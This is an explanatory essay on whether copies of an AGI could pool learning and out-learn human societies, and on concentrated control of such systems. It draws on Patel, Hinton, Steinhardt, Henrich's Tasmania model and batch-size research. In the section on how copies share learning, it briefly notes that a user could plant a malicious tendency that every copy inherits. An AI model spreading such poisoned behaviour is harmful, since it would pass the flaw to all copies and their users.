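# Why artificial general intelligence might accumulate learning faster than humans, and what unequal control of it would mean for society

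## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work a skilled person can do. People disagree about whether such a system exists yet. Much of the writing on AGI considers what would happen once many copies were at work. Humans pass knowledge on by teaching and writing, which takes years, and every newborn starts with none of it. Copies of an AI system could in principle combine what each had learned on the job and pass it all on to their successors. Their knowledge might then grow faster and faster, and whoever owned the system would own the knowledge too. The argument about learning is separate from the argument about control, and it is easy to mistake support for the first as support for the second.

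### Models, weights and copies

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Developers train the model instead of writing out the rules it follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as running examples through the model and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, and a saved version of them is called a checkpoint.

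A file of weights will run on any suitable chips, so a developer can run thousands of identical copies at once. While a copy works, it reads its context: the instructions, the documents and the conversation so far. Context can make a copy much better at its task, but it leaves the weights unchanged. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel described writing a text with a model passage by passage. The model's early suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it what he had wanted. When the session ended, the model lost what it had picked up about his style.

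Continual learning is a model's lasting improvement from experience after it has gone into use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel doubts developers will achieve it soon, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is hopeful.

### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no universally accepted definition, as Fortune (2026) noted after the head of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that it had already been achieved. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI that matches or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, uses a criterion that an employer could check, the complete automation of, say, 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

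In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with a well-educated adult by scoring ten abilities worth 10% each. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 27% and its GPT-5 got 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, which the argument about accumulated learning depends on most. OpenAI has since replaced both models. In September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Not everyone accepted this, according to the headline of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

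The argument depends less on whether a system counts as AGI than on whether it learns from its work and shares what it learns. A system with frozen weights could do most jobs well but would accumulate nothing from doing them. The argument would apply better to a system that fell short of AGI in several respects but still learned from its work and shared the results.

### Patel's two versions

The idea is older than today's models. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, listed copying, skill transfer and self-improvement among the advantages a digital mind would have over a human one. The AI researcher Richard Ngo later named three similar routes from human-level AI to something stronger, which the summary *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* lists as replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement.

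Patel restated the argument for the age of chatbots twice in 2025. The first restatement, in January, was Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later founded a company to automate work. Patel said he was only 25% sure that it roughly described how such firms would operate. He asks the reader to imagine that Google could hire a million software engineers, each with the skill and judgement of Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers. Training such an engineer would be expensive, but the firm would pay once and spread the cost over every copy. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together, and replace 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

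The next step is merging, in which a central model, "mega-Sundar", absorbs what the copies have learned from dealing with customers and fixing code, then sends out new specialised copies. Patel contrasts this with human firms, where a chief executive sees filtered reports and a new employee needs years to learn what colleagues know. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as collective brains whose inventiveness depends on how freely information moves through them. His boldest prediction is that there would be almost no miscommunication inside the firm. Nobody has built such a system, and Patel gives more reasons why merging would be valuable than evidence that it would work.

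In the June essay, Patel complained that the models of the time did not improve with practice as a human employee does. If developers solved that problem, he wrote, a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" might follow. Copies of an AI would do different jobs across the economy and combine what they learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. He thought this might produce a superintelligence quite rapidly, even without further improvements to the underlying algorithms.

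### Six premises

Taken apart, the argument needs all of the following:

1. A developer can copy a model's weights exactly.
2. Different copies can learn different things at the same time.
3. The developer can combine what the copies have learned and give the result to all of them. This is pooled learning.
4. When one copy stops, nothing it has learned disappears.
5. A system that has learned more learns faster from then on.
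6. Whoever holds the weights, and the computers to run them, holds the accumulated learning.

Exact copying is the safest of these, since weights are a digital file. Making another copy of a digital mind requires only more hardware, while a new human, by Sotala's estimate, takes nine months of gestation and then close to two or three decades to become capable of productive work.

Learning in parallel is complicated because copies that learn separately stop being identical. Copies in different workplaces meet different problems, and each copy's weights have to change if it is to keep what it learns. A hospital's version and a law firm's version therefore diverge, and someone has to merge them. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel conceded that updating one customer's weights and pooling all the customers' versions into the main model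 are separate problems, and that pooling may be the harder one. He expects developers to solve the pooling problem in time.

Copies of a model might share what they learn in several ways. Geoffrey Hinton has argued that identical models can share changes to their weights directly. The January essay also mentions written summaries. The researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that working agents could report back to a central model, which would learn from them in batches by training on their outputs, a method called distillation. Any of these methods could spread bad lessons as efficiently as good ones. Patel asks how a developer would stop a user from planting a malicious tendency that every copy inherits.

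The premise that nothing disappears holds only for learning saved in the weights or another file. In Patel's writing session, for example, the model learned something useful but lost it along with the context.

Sotala and Patel give different explanations for the claim that better learners learn faster. In Sotala's, an AGI gets better at recognising patterns, notices and corrects inefficiencies in its own workings that it had missed, and uses the time saved to find more. In Patel's August version, the best model attracts more users with harder work, their feedback makes it better, and it attracts still more users. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither explanation shows how strong the effect would be, and this is the premise most in need of measurement.

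Patel's January essay gives a good example of learning held by a firm rather than its workers. General Motors can hire any number of Tesla's engineers, but short of theft it will not get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving that trained it. Once anyone can copy skilled labour, most of what a firm owns is knowledge of this kind. The example does not show how long General Motors would need to build an equally good model.

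### Three meanings of "faster"

When writers say that AI would learn faster than people, they may mean that it would gain more experience per day, lose less knowledge when passing it on, or learn at an increasing rate. Only the last is compounding, and a system could do the other two without it.

If a worker learns one useful lesson a day, a thousand copies of that worker in a thousand workplaces might learn a thousand a day, provided no two learn the same thing. Knowledge would then grow faster, but still linearly. In practice the gain would be smaller. In his December essay, Patel predicts that the first thousand copies employed as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would learn much that the others had not.

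Some learning also requires waiting for things to happen in the world. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which a job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of it. The same arithmetic applies to copies of an AGI. If they could divide nine tenths of what there is to learn about farming, and the last tenth meant waiting for crops to grow, a thousand copies would learn about ten times as fast as one, and a million would be hardly any faster.

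Loss between generations limits how many lessons a community can accumulate. If a community adds *L* lessons in each generation and forgets a share *λ* of its stock at each handover, the stock stops growing at *L*/*λ*, where forgetting cancels learning. With 100 new lessons a generation and a loss of 20%, the ceiling is 500 lessons. Reducing the loss to 5% raises it to 2,000. Exact copying would eliminate the loss and remove the ceiling, assuming that new training did not overwrite old lessons, but the community would still add only 100 lessons a generation.

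Compounding means that the stock of knowledge affects the speed. In the simplest form,

d*K*/d*t* = *cKᵖ*

where *K* is what the system has learned so far, *c* is a constant and *p* measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new learning. At *p* = 0 the line is straight, however steep. Any *p* above zero is compounding: at 1, knowledge grows by a fixed percentage, like savings at interest, and above 1 even the percentage rises. A negative *p* describes a subject in which the easy lessons come first and each discovery leaves a harder one behind.

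Patel's AI that learns every job at once needs a great deal of experience and very little loss. It does not need a positive *p*, although the word "explosion" suggests one. His collaborator Besiroglu dislikes the phrase "intelligence explosion" and compared it on the Dwarkesh Podcast to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Replying to the June essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that the rise to superintelligence might not be so rapid if learning efficiently from few examples takes a lot of computing power. Evidence that learning compounds would have to separate the effect of earlier learning from that of extra chips, since a company with enough money can speed up learning for years by running more copies.

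### Control of use, access and income

Asymmetric control means that a few actors decide what the strongest AI does, who may use it and who gains from it. The same actors often hold all three powers, but the powers can be split among different actors.

Control of use is the power to direct the work. In Patel's automated firm, copies of one chief executive set the strategy for every product, review every change to the code and answer every customer, so the whole company follows a single plan. No employee pursues a different aim, so no employee can refuse to carry out the plan. Shareholders may also have little control. Patel expects them to know about as much as they do now, while the AI managers know everything. Shareholders could therefore collect the firm's profits without being able to judge its decisions.

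Control of access is the power to decide who may run the model. Fried reports that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. The company kept the most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. These limits were largely OpenAI's own choice, since the American government's review before release is voluntary and Europe has no such check, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Patel predicts that laboratories may also use access to gain training data, by denying their best models to companies that refuse to let them train on their sessions.

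Control of income is the power to keep what the copies earn. Sotala points out that an AGI owned by a company can accumulate property for its owner. He also reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that owners would keep making copies until a copy's wage fell to the cost of running it. Customers would then get cheap labour and the owner's profit would shrink, unless a single owner had the only copies worth hiring. Patel sees another way to keep the profit. A customer whose AI had spent months learning the business would have to start again with an untrained one to change supplier, so the supplier could charge much more.

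The control argument can hold even if the learning argument fails. If a model's weights never changed after training, it would accumulate nothing from its work, but a few companies could still decide who used it and keep the income. The reverse is also possible. In December 2025 Patel expected copies to merge their learning but saw no runaway advantage for the first laboratory to manage it, because rivals would soon work out the method and copy it. By August 2026 he still expected the copies to learn and to pool what they learned, but he had changed his forecast about the rivals and predicted that continual learning would give the leading laboratories a protection from competition that they had lacked.

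## How human groups gain and lose knowledge: the case of Tasmania

Judging whether AI systems would accumulate knowledge faster than people requires knowing how people do it. Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge that a group builds up over generations until it exceeds what any one person could invent alone. Groups can also lose such knowledge, and the best-known example is Tasmania.

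People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea flooded the land bridge, leaving some 200 km of water, and the islanders had no known contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist from whom Patel took the idea of a collective brain, set out the evidence for what happened during this isolation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004).

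Bone tools disappeared slowly. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old. In layers 4,000 years old the ratio was 15 to 1, and from about 3,500 years ago there are no bone tools. Fish bones became rarer from 5,000 years ago and were gone by 3,800 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins over their shoulders, though their ancestors had probably sewn warmer clothes in the last ice age. The Tasmanians Europeans met had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

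Henrich acknowledges that some of the missing items may never have existed on the island. He also reports a colleague's suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. He does not think the climate explains the gap, because the Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived on a similar cold coast and had bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn capes. They had kept in touch with larger populations to the north.

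### Henrich's model

Henrich assumes that Tasmanians were as clever as anyone else and looks for the cause in the number of people who learned from one another. Suppose that *N* people each have some level of skill at making nets, and that every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short. The most common shortfall is *α*, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. The learners' results also vary, by an amount that *β* measures, so a few learners surpass the best net-maker through luck or experiment.

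Henrich gives skill a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If the peak of the curve is at *m*, the average person has a skill of *m* + 0.577*β*, and the best of *N* people can expect to have *m* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*). The best person therefore leads the average by *β* ln *N*. Learners who copy that person lose *α* − 0.577*β* on average, slightly less than *α* because the lucky few pull the average up. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the lead minus the loss:

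Δ*z* = *β* ln *N* − (*α* − 0.577*β*) = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at *N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). A group below this threshold gets worse at the skill with every generation, and a group above it gets better. The threshold is about 616 learners if *α*/*β* is 7, and about 1,674 if it is 8.

Henrich illustrates the island's isolation by shrinking the pool of learners from 4,000 to 1,000. With *β* set at 1, the skill with a ratio of 8 goes from improving by 0.87 a generation to declining by 0.52. The skill with a ratio of 7 still improves, but by 0.48 instead of 1.87. Isolation would destroy the hardest skills and spare the easy ones, which fits Henrich's report that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools vanished. He estimates that the real number of learners was 800 to 1,000, out of about 4,000 islanders, because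 children did not count and men and women did different work. A gifted islander might still reinvent a lost technique, but it would soon disappear again if too few others learned it well.

Adding learners brings diminishing returns in this model because only the logarithm of group size enters the formula. Doubling their number adds 0.69*β* to each generation's gain, whether the group grows from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. The gain does not depend on how skilled the group already is, so with *N*, *α* and *β* fixed, skill rises by the same amount each generation and does not compound. Better technology could produce compounding by feeding more people or bringing them into contact. Henrich mentions this feedback but leaves it out of the equations.

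If copying were perfect, *α* and *β* would both be zero, and so would the change in skill. Everyone would match the best net-maker after one generation and then stay at that level, because improvements in the model come only from errors and experiments. If *α* were zero but people still experimented, even a tiny group would improve. Identical copies of an AI model would likewise need a source of variety, such as doing different work, to improve.

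### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that no islander could find and copy the best person in Tasmania, and that local bands had little contact with one another. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replied that assuming people could copy the island's best person made his case harder to prove. If they can learn only from the best member of their own band, *N* is smaller and losses are more likely. As evidence of contact between bands, he pointed out that hunting with dogs had spread quickly across the island and that toolmakers used stone from a quarry 80 km away. The model also does not require everyone to copy the best person. If nine learners in ten copy their parents instead, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the threshold stays the same. Read (2012) still argued that neither the Tasmanian evidence nor data on fishing in Oceania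 support the model.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised both the model's assumptions and the archaeological evidence for it. They argued that group size stops mattering if people learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common, and noted that ethnographers often find people in small societies learning from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that children learn first from their parents and later from anyone who is clearly better. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, boys learn from great elephant hunters. This seems a fair description of how people learn, so the model withstands this objection.

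The archaeological objection is harder to answer. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The islanders went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which take more skill. If that is right, Tasmania lost a simple technique and kept harder ones, the opposite of what the model implies. Vaesen and colleagues also call the canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich calls them crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. That may be so, but then Tasmania illustrates the model without testing it much.

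Comparisons between societies have not settled the matter. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible cause of complex toolkits. Two found that population mattered and six did not. In four of the six, only environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source would fail, was associated with complex tools. The results may differ between foragers and farmers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) had reported a link between population size and complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups, although Mark Collard is one of the critics.

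Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the negative studies used census figures, while the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A band of 50 that trades with its neighbours may belong to a network of thousands. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers would have to measure contact between groups, many of which no longer exist.

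### Arrowheads and fishing nets

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the size of a group. Maxime Derex, an evolutionary biologist then at the University of Montpellier, and his colleagues did this with a computer game and published the results in *Nature* in 2013. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, reports that they recruited 366 male students and put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players watched demonstrations of how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net, then had 15 rounds to make one or the other. The net earned more than the simpler arrowhead, but players failed at it more often. Players could see how well others in their group had done and choose whom to learn from.

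Larger groups developed better designs and were less likely to lose the net. The last column of the table shows how many groups would have ended up with only arrowheads if each player had independently had an 80% chance of doing so.

| Players in group | Groups | Groups making only arrowheads at the end | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
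| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The 80% comes from a dispute over the results. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of ending on the simple task. Both members of a pair would then do so 64% of the time (0.8²), and all the members of a group of sixteen about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). The observed numbers are close to these. Individual players in large groups did not do significantly better than those in small ones, but a large group was more likely to include someone who could still make a net.

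Derex regards this as support for the theory, since a larger group also has more chances of producing an expert in Henrich's model. The experiment is good evidence that groups keep skills by having many members, but weaker evidence that people learn better in large groups. The arithmetic also holds only if the players fail independently, and copies of one AI model might all fail at the same thing.

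Other experiments found that having more sources to learn from can be unhelpful or even harmful. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2019 study, people made paper planes after looking at planes from the previous round. When each person saw one earlier plane, flight distances improved over the rounds. When each person saw two or four, distances did not improve, even though the planes they saw included better ones. The researchers suspected that the extra examples overloaded people's working memory.

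Derex and Robert Boyd, one of Henrich's co-authors, later asked groups to develop a virtual remedy for a virus, partly by combining earlier discoveries. They found that more connection between people does not always produce more complex technology, according to Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology*. When everyone can see everyone else's work, a group may settle on one approach early and have fewer ideas to combine.

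### The burden of knowledge

A large society with writing is unlikely to forget how to make nets, but it faces another problem, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. People have to learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), Jones argues that innovators respond by studying for longer and by specialising. Specialists know less outside their own subject, so they have to work in teams. Each can do less alone, which reduces growth.

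Jones tested the argument on data about individual inventors and found that, over time, they had become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. An earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005), notes that doctorates had also become longer and academic collaboration more common. In a separate study of Nobel laureates and famous inventors, Jones found that they began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. They did not make up for the late start by producing more after early middle age, and the loss is greater still if people have their best ideas when young.

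Economists quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2018) estimated that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, from all causes combined. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

This gives a rough value of *p* for humans, where *p* is the exponent that measures whether knowledge helps or hinders further learning. If income stands in for knowledge and grows at 2% a year, it rises by 29% in 13 years. *p* must then be about −1.7 for each researcher's contribution to the growth rate to halve over that time. Income is a crude measure of knowledge, but *p* would be negative at any growth rate below about 5% a year. On these figures, Americans kept growth going by putting more and more people to work on research, not because knowledge made research easier.

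### What AI should be compared with

Each generation builds on what earlier ones learned. Writing lets people learn from those who have died, and schools teach in a few years what mathematicians took centuries to work out. Markets let a farmer use a tractor that she could not build, and scientists publish their findings so that strangers can check and extend them. These institutions already do much of what AI is expected to do in accumulating and sharing knowledge, and most of the knowledge in today's AI models comes from writing that people accumulated in this way. An AI that learns from its work should therefore be compared with a whole civilisation, including the AI tools that people already use.

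Henrich and colleagues describe how weavers in Tonga lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition. Later weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum collection. The specimen kept the technique from disappearing altogether, but the weavers still had to work out the method and practise it. A researcher who studied women learning the technique estimated *α* and *β* from their work and concluded that skills could plausibly be lost if the teachers were not good enough.

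A library also prevents most of the loss between generations, so AI would have only a modest advantage in storing knowledge. Its advantage in absorbing knowledge could be much larger. A student needs years to learn what is in the books of one field, and a problem that spans three fields usually requires three specialists who can explain their work to one another. A model that had learned all three fields could work on the problem alone. This would considerably ease Jones's burden of knowledge, though it would not supply know-how that nobody has written down.

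The civilisation has the advantage of numbers, at least at first. A thousand copies that pooled everything they learned would be competing with millions of researchers, who pool what they learn imperfectly but have different training and ideas. But much of what scientists learn becomes public, whereas a company can keep what its copies learn to itself. The company could learn more slowly than the rest of the world put together and still stay ahead of everyone else, because it could read whatever others published without having to publish anything in return.

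## Copies that pool what they learn: Hinton's argument and Steinhardt's estimate

The best-known argument that AI copies would out-learn people comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and worked at Google until 2023. For most of his career he assumed that the brain was the better learner. He changed his mind at the start of 2023, while trying to run neural networks on analog hardware. He later explained to the comedian Jon Stewart, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, that he did so because digital networks "can share better".

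### Mortal and immortal computers

Manufacturers use a great deal of energy and precision to make digital chips behave identically, so a model gives the same results on any of them. If the computer running a model is destroyed, anyone with a saved copy of the weights can run the model on another computer. Hinton calls such a model immortal in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

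An analog machine could learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. It would need far less power, and nobody would have to make two machines exactly alike. But its weights would be useless in another machine, and what it had learned would be lost when it broke. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and brains have the same limitation. A younger machine could acquire the older one's knowledge only by imitating its outputs, much as a student learns from a teacher in education, which Hinton calls "slow and painful".

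### How copies pool what they learn

Suppose a developer starts a thousand identical copies of a model and trains each on different text from the internet. Each copy predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word and runs backpropagation, a procedure that works out for every weight at once whether a small increase or decrease would have improved the prediction. Stewart asked why identical copies would not all arrive at the same changes. Hinton replied that they would if they were trained on the same data, but each copy gets different text. The copies then share their changes and each applies the average, so they are identical again when they start on the next batch of text.

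For example, if a weight is 0.50 and three copies compute changes of +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01, the average change is +0.01 and all three continue with 0.51.

Developers already train large models the way Hinton's example describes, by splitting the data among many chips. Pooling what copies learn while doing different tasks in different offices is a further step. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes him as saying in 2023 that whenever one model learns something, "all the others know it". That is true of copies in training, which average their changes at every step, but not of copies in use with frozen weights.

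### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton likes to compare the information in a sentence with the information that copies of a model can exchange. A sentence contains about 100 bits, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of his views. In a June 2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes, which is ten billion times as much as a sentence contains. Stellar Moments gives a version with a billion bits, which makes the ratio ten million.

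These figures measure how much data the copies exchange, which can be far more than they learn. If one copy reads a 100-bit sentence, backpropagation may adjust all trillion of its weights, and the copy then sends a trillion numbers to the others. But the others started with the same weights and use the same procedure, so they could have computed the same changes from the sentence itself. The trillion numbers therefore cannot contain more new information than the sentence did. If two copies read the same article, the second one's message adds no new information, however long it is.

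Averaging saves study time. A copy that receives a weight change has, in effect, already read a textbook that would take a person a term to read. A fairer measure of the advantage Hinton describes would be the hours of experience each copy gets from the others.

### Steinhardt's million copies

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, forecast what a large language model would be like in 2030. He estimated that its copies could do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning every day, and credited Hinton with the underlying argument. He used two methods to arrive at a figure of a million copies, each gathering experience at human speed. Together they would gather a million days of experience per day, or about 2,700 years, which he rounded down.

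The first route starts with the chips used to train a model, which the developer can then use to run copies of it. Steinhardt put the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The computation that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have been enough to generate about 900 billion tokens, or some 3,400 years of thinking at that speed.

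Steinhardt expected training runs in 2030 to use about 33,000 times as much computation as GPT-3's. Under a standard rule for sizing models, the computation needed to run a model rises with the square root of the computation used to train it, so the chips used for training could do about 180 times as much work as GPT-3's. He multiplied this by four, because GPT-3 was about four times larger than it should have been for its training computation. Applied to GPT-3's figure, these multipliers gave 2.5 million years of work at human speed. Allowing for a shortage of training text, he settled on 1.8 million years, with a middle range of 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run lasted at most 1.2 years, the chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

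Steinhardt's estimate counts the chips that the copies need for working but not for learning. His appendix assumes that training on a token takes three times as much computation as one pass through the model. If the same chips had to do both, they could support fewer than 400,000 copies, and the estimate would fall by a factor of four. That reduction is small compared with his other uncertainties.

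The second route starts from the number of users. A company that serves a million people at once must be running the equivalent of a million copies. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023. Assuming a few minutes of text for each, Steinhardt estimated its output at 50,000 person-days per day. Twenty times as many users, roughly 250 million a day, would raise that to a million person-days.

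That assumption now looks cautious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. If a third of them used it on a given day, that would have passed Steinhardt's figure about five years ahead of his date. A million copies is therefore a reasonable number, but it is less clear how much they would learn.

### A million first days

If a million people each spend one day at medical school, their time adds up to about 2,700 years, but they have all learned only the first day's material. Someone who studied for 2,700 years could use each year's lessons to understand the next year's, and could run an experiment, think about the result and design a better one.

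Pooling closes part of this gap. If the copies share at noon what they learned in the morning, they can all build on it in the afternoon. Pooling more often allows more rounds of this, but each round must last at least as long as it takes to find out whether something worked.

A developer could also run fewer copies faster. Steinhardt expected models to think at about five times human speed, and he argued that a developer could raise this to 125 times if it accepted a drop in total output to a fifth. On his numbers, the chips that support 1.5 million copies at human speed would then run 2,400 copies at the higher speed. The extra speed would help much more in mathematics, where a copy can check a proof entirely on a computer, than in sales, where it has to wait for customers to reply.

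### How many copies can usefully learn at once

Even when copies pool their changes at every step, extra copies eventually help very little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when this happens. A batch is the set of examples that a model learns from before each change to its weights. Each example gives a noisy indication of which way the weights should move, and the model uses the average. Doubling a small batch makes this average much more accurate and allows a bigger step, but the average of a very large batch is already accurate, so doubling it hardly helps.

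The point where this changes depends on how much the examples disagree. McCandlish and colleagues add up the variance of the proposed changes over all the weights and divide it by the squared length of the average change. The result, the gradient noise scale, roughly predicts the critical batch size. Let *C* be the critical batch size and *B* the batch size in use. If *S* is the smallest possible number of steps to a given level of performance, and *E* the smallest possible number of examples, then

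steps needed = *S*(1 + *C*/*B*)

examples needed = *E*(1 + *B*/*C*)

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times critical | 1.01 | 101 |

Below the critical size, adding copies cuts training time nearly in proportion to their number. Going from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45% but requires 5.5 times as many examples. Increasing the size further saves almost no time.

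McCandlish and colleagues say their derivation relies on "many unfounded assumptions", such as that training always uses the best step size. The equations still fitted most of their training runs well, but the noise scale predicted the critical size only to within about a factor of ten. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* describes the same levelling-off in newer language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights.

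McCandlish and colleagues found a critical batch size of 20 for a small network that learned to reproduce photographs of house numbers, and one of more than 10 million for a system that played the team game Dota 2. The critical size typically grew at least tenfold during a training run, because a model learns common patterns first and the rarer ones take more examples to detect. This supports Steinhardt, who cited the work as a reason to think that a million copies could learn together without much waste. Copies with difficult and varied jobs are the most likely to benefit from large batches.

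The waste also depends on how often the copies pool. A million copies working at 500 tokens a minute produce 500 million tokens a minute. If the critical batch size were 10 million tokens, a figure borrowed from Dota only for illustration, the copies would have to average their changes every 1.2 seconds to stay at that size. If they averaged them once a minute, the batch would be 50 times the critical size, and they would need 51 times the minimum number of examples. A copy that works on a job all day and learns only in the evening whether it succeeded would not have useful changes to share every 1.2 seconds.

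The developer could instead save the day's records and train one central model on them in many smaller batches, which would waste much less of the experience. But the working copies would no longer exchange weight changes, and the central model would have to train on everything they sent. This method is closer to Beren Millidge's proposal, in which agents bring their lessons back to a central model, than to Hinton's.

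### Repeated lessons and slow learners

Each additional copy may also contribute less that is new. Patel doubted that a millionth AI consultant would see much that the others had missed, and suggested that total learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. He did not propose an exponent, but Steinhardt's estimate of 2,700 years of learning a day would change greatly with it. If learning rose with the square root of the number of copies, a million copies would learn a thousand times as much as one, and the estimate would fall to 2.7 years a day. With an exponent of 0.8, it would be about 170 years. Spreading the copies over thousands of different occupations should keep the exponent higher than putting them all in one.

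Steinhardt's unit also counts experience, and a model may learn less from an hour of experience than a person does. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Hinton pointed out that people live for only about two billion seconds. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections to learn with in that time. Hinton put the biggest language models at about a trillion connections and trillions of examples. He thinks the brain may use a different learning procedure, better suited to scarce experience.

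If a model needed 100 times as much experience as a person to learn the same job, a million copies would learn about as much as 10,000 people. Nobody knows the actual ratio, and it surely differs between jobs. Hinton noted that chess programs can produce as much experience as they need by playing against themselves. He expects models to do something similar in mathematics by reasoning. But a model cannot produce its own experience of how a particular hospital works.

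The figure of 2,500 years is therefore a plausible estimate of how much the copies could experience in a day, but probably far too high an estimate of how much they would learn. Even so, no human organisation has 10,000 workers who all finish the day knowing what every other worker has learned.

### Merging copies that have grown apart

All of this assumes that the developer can combine the copies' changes. Copies that average their changes after every step never differ by much. But copies that have spent a month in different workplaces may have changed in incompatible ways, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could merge them.

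Skeptics point to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model to get worse at old tasks when it trains on a new one. If learning one job damages another, then adding up the weight changes from a million jobs may not produce a model that can do them all. Storage is also limited, since a model with seven billion 32-bit weights can hold at most 28 gigabytes of information. Once it is full, new knowledge has to displace old.

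Others reply that training on many chips already merges separately computed changes. Large training runs often let some machines work from slightly outdated weights, and they still succeed, though less efficiently. A developer also would not need to merge a million versions, because on most days most copies would learn little that the others need. Each copy could send a few kilobytes of text about anything unexpected it had encountered, and a central model could train on these reports and issue an update every hour.

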